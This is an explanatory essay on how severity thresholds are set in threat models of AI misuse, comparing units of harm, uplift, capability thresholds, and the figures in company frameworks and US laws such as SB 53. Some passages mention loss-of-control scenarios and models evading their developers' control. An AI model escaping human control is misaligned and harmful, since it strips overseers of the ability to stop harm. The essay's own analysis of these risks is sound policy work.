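# Setting the Severity of Harm in Threat Models of AI Misuse

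## What a severity threshold does in a threat model

A threat model of AI misuse is an explicit account of how somebody might use an AI system to cause harm, including the actor, the target, the steps from intention to harm, and the outcome. AI developers, independent researchers and specialists in fields such as biosecurity write these accounts to decide what to test, because a system that can write software and explain laboratory science has too many possible uses to test them all. They borrowed the practice from cybersecurity and national security, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

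A severity threshold is the smallest harm that falls within the scope of a threat model, company policy or law. Every threat model has one, though it is sometimes unstated. The threshold may be a number of deaths, a sum of money or just a phrase such as "severe harm".

### The parts of a threat model

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, build scenarios from an actor, a target and a vector, meaning the type of attack. For cyberattacks, the actors fall into five levels, from amateur hackers to the most capable states, and the targets include banks, hospitals and transport systems. Combining the three lists gives 560 possible scenarios. They drop those that history or common sense makes unlikely, such as an amateur attacking a well-guarded military network. For each remaining scenario, they write out the pathway, the ordered steps that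 the actor must complete before anyone comes to harm.

Severity most obviously affects the outcome, for which the assessor picks a type of harm and a unit. Murray and colleagues use economic damage in US dollars for cyberattacks. The choice also affects the other parts of the threat model. An assessor who cares only about very large losses will look at different targets, and so at actors able to reach them.

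### Severity, probability and risk

Severity is how much harm an event does if it happens, and probability is how likely it is to happen. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of the two. Regulators can consider the same severity and still accept very different probabilities. The paper cites a survey in which the yearly probability that regulators accept for 1,000 deaths ranges from one in a million to one in a hundred billion, depending on the industry and the country.

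For misuse, the usual way to combine the two is expected harm. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write it for each pathway as

expected harm per year = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts per year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and h the harm per success. Murray and colleagues split N further, into the number of actors and the attempts each one makes, since an AI system might draw in new people as well as speed up those already at work.

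Some invented figures:

| Case | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment frauds against small firms | 200 | 5% | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Attack on a national payment system | 1 | 0.1% | $1 billion | $1 million |
| The same frauds, with AI help | 300 | 6% | $150,000 | $2.7 million |

Without AI, the frauds and the attack on the payment system have the same expected harm, although a single successful attack is ten thousand times as severe as a single fraud. Someone who ranks scenarios by expected harm alone will rank them equally. Someone with a severity threshold of $500 million per event will drop the frauds, including the $1.7 million a year that AI help adds to them, and keep the attack on the payment system. Neither has made an arithmetic mistake, and many safety regulators do treat single large events separately.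 Koessler and colleagues report that these regulators set one limit for the risk of death to an individual and another for the risk that a single event kills a group of people.

### Uplift

The $1.7 million in the example results from uplift, which is how much an AI system increases an actor's chance of success, or the harm done, beyond what the tools already available allow. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) separates efficacy uplift (a better chance of success), volume uplift (more attacks) and target uplift (larger, more valuable or better-defended victims). These correspond roughly to P, N and h, all of which changed in the example.

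Target uplift is the kind of uplift that can move a scenario across a severity threshold, and it is easy to leave out. In their main cyber calculation, Anterola and colleagues let AI raise the number of attacks and the success rate but hold the harm per successful attack fixed. This keeps the model simple, but it means the calculation cannot show small attacks turning into large ones. Their general formula does allow harm per event to change.

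Researchers can measure uplift directly by comparing how people perform a task with and without AI assistance, in what Murray and colleagues call an uplift study. Companies have chosen different baselines for this comparison. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum found that Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessments, while Meta counted only outcomes that nobody could already achieve with existing tools, including other advanced AI models. A moving baseline allows what the Forum calls "risk creep", in which each new model adds a little risk, no single addition looks alarming, and the total keeps growing.

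Koessler and colleagues want the increase stated in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Many policies give neither an absolute nor a relative figure. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) write that the phrase "meaningful uplift" points at the right concern but isn't quantitative enough to be enforced consistently.

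### From a judgement about harm to a capability threshold

AI companies mostly write their rules as capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of company policies by the research organisation METR, describes them as levels that would pose severe risk and require new mitigations. A risk threshold instead limits the probability of a given amount of harm. In a template from Koessler and colleagues, the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause X amount of damage must not increase by more than Y percentage points, where X is the severity threshold.

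They also set out how to get from harm to capability. The company states a risk threshold, models the pathways from AI capabilities to harm, and then looks for the capabilities at which the estimated risk would pass the threshold. In the invented attack on the payment system, the attacker makes one attempt a year with a 0.1% chance of success. If the company decides that the yearly probability of a $1 billion loss may rise by at most 0.1 percentage points, then AI help may at most double the attacker's chance, to 0.2%. The company then has to work out what a system would need to be able to do to double it.

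Murray and colleagues asked experts questions such as how likely it is that a crime group with full access to an AI system could develop a given type of malware, if a certain test task were the hardest one the system could solve. Asking this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty gives a rough curve from test results to probabilities at that step. The capability threshold belongs at the test result where the overall probability, combined across all steps, reaches the limit.

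Companies follow the same order but use fewer numbers. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google traces the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then sets its "critical capability levels" at the minimum capabilities those paths require. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) still described in May as the foundation of its approach, also starts from threat models of severe harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) objects that only an internal OpenAI group approves those threat models and that no outside party validates them.

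The derivation may not work as well as it should. Koessler and colleagues complained in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and paid little attention to how likely that was. Leaving out likelihood can make a capability threshold too strict, since attackers may lack access to the model, or society may strengthen its defences. Two years later, Anterola and colleagues still call the published thresholds ad hoc, with limited justification. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 22 experts, stress that a capability is a source of risk and not itself a risk, and they find no consensus on the best way to model how capabilities lead to risk. Anterola and colleagues decline to propose a number for biological weapons because there are almost no past attacks to check an estimate against.

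Koessler and colleagues recommend that, for now, companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. That seems right while the estimates are this poor. Companies should still be precise about severity, because the severity threshold is a choice they can state exactly today, whereas the probability of an attack has to be estimated from thin data. Without a stated severity threshold, outsiders have little basis for judging whether a capability threshold is too high or too low.

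### Scope, tests and obligations

The severity threshold determines which scenarios are in scope. Threat modelling for cyberattacks typically begins with the most severe outcomes, such as destructive attacks on critical infrastructure, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Analysts can also start from what a model can do, ask what misuse it would allow, and then use the threshold to filter out the less severe scenarios.

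The scope of a threat model depends on the time window and how dangers are grouped, as well as on the figure for harm. Koessler and colleagues point out that a twelve-month window would suit the business calendar but could leave out biological weapons, which may take several years to develop. Grouping affects how much total risk a limit allows. The US once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch (debris, toxic release and blast), then replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. This barely changed the total, but applying the new limit to each danger separately would have roughly tripled the allowed risk.

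Severity also determines which stages and tasks an assessor has to test. For example, one swindler might plan to cheat a neighbour out of her savings, while another plans to cheat a thousand pensioners in a week. Both have to invent a convincing story and open a bank account. The first swindler then has to visit the neighbour once, but the second has to hold a thousand conversations and find a way to withdraw the money before the bank freezes the account. Testing whether an AI system can write a convincing story is relevant to both plans, but it doesn't show whether the system can help with the additional tasks that the larger fraud requires.

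The chance that a plan succeeds is the product of the chances of success at each stage, given success at the earlier stages. Suppose the preparation works 40% of the time in both plans, and the final stage works 50% of the time against the neighbour and 1% of the time against the thousand. The overall chances are then 20% and 0.4%. Perfect preparation would raise them to 50% and 1%, so AI help with preparation could multiply either chance by at most 2.5. Help with the final stage could multiply the chance of the larger plan by as much as 100.

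The early stage still matters for the larger plan. Raising the plan's chance of success from 0.4% to 1% adds six expected victims per attempt, compared with 0.3 for the plan aimed at the neighbour. But an assessor with a threshold of a thousand victims who tests only the storytelling misses the final stage, where AI could change the most. She should also consider more than one way to complete that stage. If the swindler has three independent ways to take out the money, each with a 1% chance, the final stage succeeds about 3% of the time (1 − 0.99³). Anterola and colleagues find a similar imbalance in biological testing, where most evaluations cover early stages and there are no agreed tests for the late stages, which have the most severe potential consequences.

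Finally, a severity threshold helps determine when someone must act on a test result. The Frontier Model Forum describes an "if-then" structure in which a developer whose model reaches a capability that could enable extreme harm must judge whether its safeguards make further training or release acceptable. Google now has "tracked" levels for significant harm and critical levels for severe harm. A model that reaches either must be assessed for the risk that remains after safeguards, but only the critical levels require a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable.

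### Why company frameworks keep to severe, large-scale harm

The Frontier Model Forum gives four criteria for the risks that belong in a company's framework for its most advanced models:

- The model adds risk beyond what existing tools, such as search engines, already make possible.
- The harm could be severe and large in scale.
- There is a credible pathway to it, even if the event is unlikely.
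- The harm could be instantaneous or irreversible, which may leave developers no time to react.

The Forum reasons that these frameworks can require a company to limit a release or pause development, and that such strong measures make sense only where repairing the damage afterward would not work. Sorting risks by severity also lets a company put more effort into the more severe ones. Many developers handle other risks under broader policies.

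OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* has a similar list of five criteria: plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. The main addition is "measurable", which is slightly awkward because a harm can be just as large when nobody has found a way to test for it. Both lists also give more weight to sudden disasters than to losses that build up slowly, however large the total becomes. The Forum acknowledges that developers share no standard figure for "severe". It describes the term as severe harm to many people, or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars.

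## Choosing the unit of harm: deaths, money or disruption

The Frontier Model Forum's description of "severe" covers both people and money but doesn't specify how many dollars are as bad as one death. Many thresholds have the same gap. Assessors choose a unit before they choose a number, and the unit already determines much of how harms rank. A poisoning, a bank theft and a power cut can change places when the assessor switches from counting deaths to counting dollars or days without electricity.

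### Deaths and injuries

Anterola and colleagues call casualties the natural unit for biological weapons. They use dollars for cyberattacks but don't convert biological harm into dollars, because the conversion would add another disputable number to a calculation that already lacks evidence. Also, the attacker in the usual biological scenario targets a civilian population, so the number of people who fall ill or die closely reflects the attacker's goal.

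A casualty is a person who dies or is injured, so a casualty count can treat very different harms as equal. The US regulator of trucks and buses uses a medical scale that runs from minor to fatal. *Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025) gives each level a weight relative to a death, such as 0.003 for a minor injury, 0.105 for a serious one and 0.593 for a critical one. On these weights, fifty serious injuries are about as bad as five deaths, and fifty critical injuries are about as bad as thirty. An attack that mostly injures people can therefore reach a threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries with much less total harm than one that mostly kills them.

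Summaries of a definition can easily leave out serious injury. In one part of a paper, Anterola and colleagues say that SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, covers death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Elsewhere in the paper, they say it covers more than 50 deaths. An assessor who used the deaths-only summary would exclude a chemical release that killed ten people and seriously injured two hundred.

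Illness is harder to weigh than injury. The US Department of Health and Human Services recommends low, central and high values for preventing a death, but says it cannot recommend a value for each type of nonfatal illness (HHS, 2021). Anyone who wants to count months of illness after a biological attack therefore has to choose and justify a weight for them.

Delayed deaths are also hard to count. Some victims of a toxic exposure die years afterwards, and an attack on a hospital's computers may kill patients whose operations the hospital postponed. Their death certificates probably won't mention the attack. An assessor can choose to count only deaths within a fixed period, which is simple but misses later ones. An assessor can instead estimate excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number normally expected. This estimate includes indirect victims but has a wide margin of error. The two methods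 could easily put the same hospital attack on opposite sides of a threshold of 50 deaths, so the assessor has to state in the threat model which one was used.

A plain death count is the same for fifty children as for fifty people in their nineties, and it leaves out survivors who never fully recover. It also gives a score of zero to an attack on crops or livestock that ruins thousands of farmers without making anybody ill. Assessors who count deaths will rank chemical and biological scenarios and cyberattacks on hospitals first, and will drop nearly all fraud and data theft.

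### Money

Money looks like the more exact unit, but "a billion dollars of damage" can mean several different sums. Suppose that an attacker shuts down a port's computers for a week (the figures are invented):

- The port spends $20 million replacing ruined equipment. This is property damage.
- Its insurers pay out $90 million, which is the insured loss. The payout covers some of the other costs on this list, so adding it to them would count the same money twice.
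- The port and the government spend $60 million on investigators, overtime and new software. This is the response cost.
- Businesses waiting for goods lose $1.2 billion in sales, although they recover part of that the following month. This belongs to the wider economic loss.

An assessor could honestly report any of these figures. The attack's property damage is one-fiftieth of a $1 billion threshold, but its economic loss may pass the same threshold, depending on how many of the lost sales the businesses recover. Stolen money is also hard to count. A ransom is a loss to the port but income to the gang, so an economist adding up losses to society as a whole might leave it out, while the port would include it.

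Estimates of real totals vary at least as much. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of $500 billion a year for global cybercrime, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate covers direct losses, response costs and spending on defence, but not stolen intellectual property or damaged reputations, which are harder to measure. The FBI's figure for 2024 is $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth as much, because it includes only the losses reported in the 859,532 complaints it received. Neither figure is directly comparable to the money threshold in SB 53, which refers to property damage from a single incident. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the $500 billion as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

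For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, nine cybersecurity specialists estimated how AI would change each part of one attack scenario. They disagreed much more about quantities, including the damage per attack, than about the chances of success, partly because dollar estimates, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit.

Governments sometimes set different dollar thresholds for different kinds of damage. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cite the thresholds that the US Department of Homeland Security used for national-level events in 2011. The threshold was $100 million in direct losses for an earthquake, a flood or a cyberattack on physical infrastructure, but $1 billion for a cyberattack on data. Stix and colleagues adjusted the $1 billion figure to about $1.4 billion for inflation. If a law or policy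 sets a threshold in dollars and doesn't index it to inflation, it will cover smaller and smaller events as prices rise.

The most serious fault of money as a unit is that it gives more weight to harm suffered by the rich. A week-long power cut costs far more in a financial centre than in a poor rural province, even though it may harm people in the province more. Assessors who count dollars will rank ransomware, large frauds and attacks on suppliers with many customers near the top. Unless they also put a price on lives, they will leave out an attack that kills forty people but damages nothing expensive.

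### Disruption

Some attacks do most of their harm by cutting off a service. An assessor can measure the disruption by multiplying the number of people affected by how long they go without it. If two million people lose power for three days, that is six million person-days.

Six million people without power for one day gives the same number of person-days as two million without it for three. Most people would manage for one day, but over three days food spoils and batteries run out. Stix and colleagues cite evidence that the economic cost of a blackout rises with its duration. Recording the number of people and the duration alongside their product is safer, because a reader can then tell a long local failure from a brief national one.

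The assessor also has to say which services count. Official lists of critical infrastructure cover more than power, water and hospitals. The sixteen critical sectors the White House named in 2013 include commercial facilities, such as hotels and shopping centres, so an attack on a hotel chain's booking system could technically qualify as "serious disruption to critical infrastructure". A narrower list, limited to services that people need within days to stay alive and safe, would fit most threat models better. The threshold also needs a rule for partial failures, such as when a hospital goes back to paper records and stays open but treats fewer patients.

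Disruption can sometimes be measured in money. The US Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), for example, includes the cost of congestion in the cost of a crash. This works well enough for a blocked motorway, but less well for a week without ambulances, where much of the harm is deaths and fear.

Person-days of disruption suit cyberattacks on power grids, water companies and payment systems, which may kill few people directly and destroy little property. They don't capture theft of any size, or an attack that kills dozens of people in an afternoon without shutting anything down.

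### Converting deaths into dollars

Government economists regularly compare deaths with money, using a figure called the value of a statistical life. HHS gives an example with 10,000 people. Each is willing to pay $1,000 to reduce the chance of dying in a given year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and one fewer of them would be expected to die:

10,000 × $1,000 = $10 million
10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 death

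The value of a statistical life in this group is therefore $10 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) explains that people often misunderstand the term. It is a price for small reductions in risk, not for any particular person's life. In the 1960s and 1970s, analysts instead used the victim's expected earnings, which left out nearly everything families and friends lose.

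The US Department of Transportation values a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), whose current version took effect in March 2026. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million. The department has kept the method it adopted in 2013, so the increase comes entirely from higher prices and real incomes.

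For that method, researchers compare jobs that are alike except for the risk of death and work out how much extra the more dangerous ones pay. The department found fifteen suitable studies and averaged the results of nine. It left out two with implausibly high results, equivalent to about $22 million and $36 million in 2012 dollars, and others that covered only narrow groups or used weaker data on risk. These exclusions seem reasonable, but they mean the published figure depends partly on judgement. The method also assumes that workers know how dangerous their jobs are.

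The main objection to using this figure for AI misuse is that it applies to small risks, while threat models deal with large ones. At $14.2 million per statistical life, removing a 1 in 10,000 risk of death is worth $1,420 to each person. Removing a 1 in 100 risk would be worth $142,000, which most people couldn't pay. The US Department of Transportation accepts that a constant value is inappropriate for much larger risks, because willingness to pay stops rising in proportion to the risk once the payment takes up a substantial part of a person's income.

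Economists who study disasters disagree on whether to adjust the value of a statistical life up or down. Hammitt (2020), in *Valuing mortality risk in the time of COVID-19*, notes that a value of $10 million would make preventing 100,000 deaths worth $1 trillion, and he finds reasons to think this is too high. But *Averting Catastrophes that Kill* points out that people would pay much more than the standard figure to avoid certain or highly probable death. Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, express a loss of life as an equivalent fall in consumption and calculate that avoiding major pandemics would be worth 10% or more of annual consumption. But they take the value of a statistical life as an input, so their result has some of the same problems.

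Other critics object to using one number for everybody. *Euthanizing the value of a statistical life*, an article in an environmental economics journal, argues that the search for a single figure is misguided because estimates should reflect the type of risk and the people who face it. The US Department of Transportation deliberately ignores age and income, partly for policy reasons. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's 2024 guidance instead valued people under 18 at twice the adult figure, up to about $26 million, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. The Commission (2026) withdrew that guidance in February, after nearly two years, and went back to its earlier method, which it described as consistent with other federal agencies.

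Using the same value for every death also raises a question of fairness. Workers in dangerous jobs receive higher pay for the risk. Waisman (2026), in *At Risk with No Benefit*, objects to regulators applying the same value to people who gain nothing from the activity that endangers them, such as the neighbours of a polluting factory. Victims of an AI-assisted attack are in a similar position, and somebody also intends to harm them. It would be reasonable to value their deaths above $14.2 million, though it is hard to say by how much.

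Despite these problems, the figure is useful for checking whether a threshold is roughly consistent, but it shouldn't be the basis for setting one.

### The exchange rates inside a threshold

A threshold stated as either a number of people or an amount of money implies a dollar value per person, equal to the amount divided by the number. SB 53's figures of 50 casualties or $1 billion imply $20 million per casualty. The table compares this with a threshold of 10,000 deaths or $100 billion, and with the bottom of OpenAI's ranges for severe harm, 1,000 casualties or $100 billion.

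| Threshold | Implied value per person | Value of the human part at $14.2 million per death | Part that is easier to reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 casualties or $1 billion | $20 million | $710 million | Casualties |
| 10,000 deaths or $100 billion | $10 million | $142 billion | Money |
| 1,000 casualties or $100 billion | $100 million | $14.2 billion | Casualties |

The table assumes that every casualty dies. If they all survive with serious injuries, and the weight of 0.105 applies, fifty casualties are worth about $75 million and a thousand about $1.5 billion. The casualty parts are then far easier to reach than the money parts.

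Because the two parts are joined by "or", an event is in scope if it meets either one, so nobody has to accept that a death is worth $20 million or $100 million to apply the threshold. But if the two parts represent different amounts of harm, the threshold is higher in some fields than in others. At the bottom of OpenAI's ranges, a biological scenario qualifies with harm worth about $14 billion, while a purely financial cyberattack needs seven times as much. A company might want this difference, because businesses can recover from losing money and many people would say that $14.2 million is too low a value to put on a murder victim's life. If so, the company should state its reason, because otherwise outsiders can't tell whether it chose the ratio deliberately or just picked two round numbers.

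Joining the two parts of a threshold with "or" also means that deaths and financial losses are never added together. Under a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion, an attack that kills 40 people and causes $900 million in property damage is out of scope, although its total harm is nearly $1.5 billion at $14.2 million per death. An attack that kills 51 people and damages nothing is in scope, with a total of about $724 million. An assessor can fix this by also including events that come close on both counts, such as any event that reaches 60% of each part.

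### One unit or several

Three invented scenarios show what an assessor gains and loses by measuring all harm in one unit. The last column values each death at $14.2 million and adds the economic loss.

| Scenario | Deaths | Economic loss | Person-days without a service | Total in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic release | 60 | $40 million | 200,000 | $892 million |
| Attack that wipes manufacturers' data | 0 | $2 billion | 0 | $2 billion |
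| Three-day power cut for two million people | 5 | $300 million | 6 million | $371 million |

A different scenario ranks first under each unit. With a single threshold of $1 billion in total harm, only the data attack is in scope. A threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion also includes the toxic release. The power cut is included only if the assessor adds a threshold for disruption, perhaps five million person-days.

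The formula for expected harm produces a single total only if every kind of harm is in the same unit, and a single total is easier to compare with a limit or with the cost of a safeguard. But the conversion rate can decide the result without anybody noticing. If the assessor in this example had used $20 million per death, the value implied by SB 53, the toxic release would have been valued at $1.24 billion and stayed in scope.

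Scoring the units side by side avoids this, but it leaves the assessor without an overall ranking and with a temptation to add units until everything qualifies. For most threat models, it is probably best to put deaths and serious injuries, economic loss, and person-days in separate columns, each with its own threshold. The assessor can run the expected-harm formula once per column and add a converted total as a check, using a low and a high value for a death instead of a single figure. Some governments already score several kinds of harm this way in their national risk assessments.

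### Persistence and irreversibility

Two events with the same number of deaths can differ in how hard they are to stop. A toxic release may be over within an hour, while a contagious disease or self-copying malware continues to do harm until somebody contains it. A death count made on the first day would badly understate the harm from the disease.

Stix and colleagues treat this as a separate dimension, which they call persistence. They study loss of control, where humans can no longer direct or stop an AI system. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which 12 were concrete enough to estimate the economic impact. They plotted those 12 by severity and persistence. Severity covers how many people an event affects and how badly, while persistence covers how hard it is to stop the AI system from doing further harm and to interrupt the harmful process it has already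 started. The idea also applies to misuse, with the attacker in place of the AI system.

Both axes run from 0 to 100 on a logarithmic scale:

score = 100 × log₁₀(dollars) / log₁₀(550 trillion)

An event that costs $1 scores 0, one that costs $1.4 billion scores 62, and one that costs $550 trillion, a figure for human extinction, scores 100. The mildest of the 12 scenarios, at $30 billion, scores 71. The remaining 29 points cover an increase in cost of about 18,000-fold, so distances on the graph are easy to misread.

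A bigger weakness is that Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for both axes, because the scenarios said little about how long the harm would last. Every point therefore has equal scores for severity and persistence, and the graph contains no more information than a list of 12 costs. Using dollars for both also counts duration twice, since a longer blackout already costs more. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that severity and persistence aren't always equivalent and invite better methods. The obvious improvement is to measure persistence as the number of days until a competent response could stop the harm from spreading.

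Persistence in this sense differs from irreversibility, which means that nobody can undo the harm afterwards. Deaths in a toxic release are irreversible even though the release is soon over. A ransomware outbreak may spread for weeks and still leave files that victims can restore from backups. The Frontier Model Forum and OpenAI both include irreversible harm in their criteria for severe risks, but a long-lasting event can overwhelm hospitals and emergency services even if the damage is repairable. A threat model can cover both by recording, alongside the main units, the time needed to stop the harm and the share of it that nobody could repair.

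## Where companies and US laws draw the line

Most published severity thresholds that contain a number are at one of two levels. California, New York and Illinois set theirs at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI sets its threshold at thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars. Even at the lowest reading of OpenAI's wording (1,000 people or $100 billion), its threshold is about 20 times the states' for people and 100 times theirs for money.

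### Company policies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" in a footnote, and the definition counts grave injuries as well as deaths. OpenAI tracks an area of capability closely only if a plausible threat model in that area ends in harm this severe, and it commits to not releasing a sufficiently capable model until safeguards have reduced the risk enough. In April 2025 it tracked three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The potential for severe harm isn't enough on its own to get an area onto the list. Nuclear weapons could kill thousands of people, but OpenAI left nuclear and radiological threats in a separate group for further research because they didn't meet all its criteria.

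Anthropic (2023) released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and by May 2026 the policy had reached version 3.3. The 2023 text gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of large-scale devastation, similar to OpenAI's figures. But Anthropic uses a far lower threshold in its proposals for legislation. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) refers only to "significant death, injury, or damage" in the main text, and a footnote recommends that lawmakers follow the definition in California's SB 53.

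xAI came out close to the legislators. Its August 2025 framework concentrates on attacks that could cause more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Google distinguishes "significant" from "severe" harm, and Meta, Amazon and Microsoft also relied on descriptions instead of casualty figures in the frameworks they published in February 2025. A word like "severe" leaves a company free to use judgement in cases nobody foresaw. It also leaves outsiders unable to tell whether a poisoning that kills 80 people is in scope.

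### State laws and the federal draft

California's first bill, SB 1047, set its damage threshold at $500 million and used the phrase "mass casualties" without giving a number. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and convened a working group, whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53. An early version of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but by September 2025 the death threshold was down to 50.

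Halving the casualty figure was odd, because legislators were weakening the bill in most other ways. *SB 53* (2025), the committee's September analysis, lists the amendments they made to satisfy opponents, which dropped independent audits, raised the revenue at which a developer counts as large from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The list doesn't include the change to the casualty figure.

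New York's RAISE Act also originally set its threshold at 100 people, but legislators later amended it to match California's law. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to those of the other two states. The Illinois law and the amended New York law take effect on 1 January 2027.

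On 16 October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft federal bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government stop the release or use of a model that posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damages or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to order this. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the bill as an early, private draft, and it is one of several proposals before Congress.

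The table gives the thresholds in the order of this account. Quotation marks show exact wording.

| Source and date | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" | "hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage" |
| Anthropic's first policy, September 2023 | Thousands of deaths | Hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| xAI, August 2025 | More than 100 deaths | Over $1 billion in damage |
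| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Mass casualties, with no number | $500 million in damage |
| SB 53, early version, 2025 | "more than 100 deaths" (committee's summary) | "$1 billion in damage" (committee's summary) |
| SB 53, enacted September 2025 | "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" | More than $1 billion "in damage to, or loss of, property" |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Virtually the same as SB 53 | Virtually the same as SB 53 |
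| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" | More than $1 billion "in damage to, or loss of, property" |
| Federal draft, reported by CNA, October 2026 | "killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people" | "more than US$1 billion in damages" |

The state laws and the reported federal draft both join the figures for deaths and damages with "or", so an event needs to meet only one of them. Summaries can obscure this. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the range in US bills as "more than 50–100 deaths and more than $1 billion in damages", which a hurried reader could take to mean that an event must meet both conditions. If both were required, the toxic release in the previous section, with 60 deaths and $40 million in losses, would be out of scope, as would nearly every attack that kills people without destroying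 expensive property.

SB 53 counts deaths and serious injuries together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries, a total of 51 people, would meet its threshold. The Assembly committee's synopsis of the bill mentions only deaths, but the definition on the next page includes injuries.

### Which events count

A reader who knows only the two figures will get the scope of SB 53 badly wrong. In the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), harm of any size counts as a catastrophic risk only if it arises from a model doing one of three things:

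- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Read literally, the condition about human oversight excludes attacks that people supervise throughout. Suppose a criminal group plans a cyberattack, has an AI system write most of the software, and supervises the operation from start to finish. The definition would leave this attack out even if it caused $200 billion in damage. A court could decide that the group's supervision wasn't "meaningful", but that would be a strange conclusion if the group had managed the attack closely. The part about weapons has no such condition, so SB 53 covers deliberate misuse mainly where people want a weapon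 of one of the four listed kinds.

The reported federal draft instead covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developers' controls. It leaves out chemical weapons. If the reports are accurate, the government couldn't use this power against a model that was about to help somebody poison 3,000 people with a chemical weapon. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) points out that AI-powered fraud is missing too. The reports don't mention a condition about human oversight for cyberattacks, so the draft may cover more cyberattacks than SB 53 does.

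The draft also requires the risk to be imminent, whereas SB 53 requires it to be "foreseeable and material". Neither phrase includes a probability. Imminence is a poor fit for biological weapons, which may take several years to develop, as Koessler and colleagues noted in discussing time windows. A model might give an attacker decisive help early in that period, when the danger would not yet look imminent.

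### Clauses about cause and money

The state laws count only harm from a single incident. Five hundred separate thefts of $10 million each would not meet the threshold, even though they total $5 billion. The definition leaves unclear where one incident ends and another begins, so it is hard to apply to malware that spreads to thousands of firms over several weeks.

Under SB 53, a model doesn't have to be the sole cause of the harm, because the developer's activities need only "materially contribute" to it. HB 3506, a bill that has been before the Illinois General Assembly, has a threshold of more than 100 people and a stricter causal requirement that the developer's activities "will result in" the harm. Almost any AI-assisted attack also needs a determined attacker and some luck, so a developer could argue about "result in" indefinitely. "Materially contribute" is easier to satisfy but just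 as hard to measure. Most people would call it material if a model raised a group's chance of success from 10% to 30%, but lawyers could argue either way about a rise from 10% to 11%. Jackson and colleagues made the same complaint about "meaningful uplift" in company policies.

A risk doesn't count if it comes from information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" elsewhere. How much this excludes depends on what "form" means. A model could use only facts found in libraries and still save somebody months of work by choosing the right ones and explaining them in detail. If the clause excluded that kind of help, the reference to "expert-level assistance" a few lines earlier would cover very little. It therefore seems better to read the clause narrowly, as excluding only output that repeats what a textbook already says in much the same way.

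Under the clause, the other source can't be a foundation model, meaning a general-purpose AI model of the kind the law regulates. A developer therefore can't excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives the same one. This prevents some of the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum warned about. OpenAI similarly asks whether an outcome was already possible with the tools of 2021, without advanced AI.

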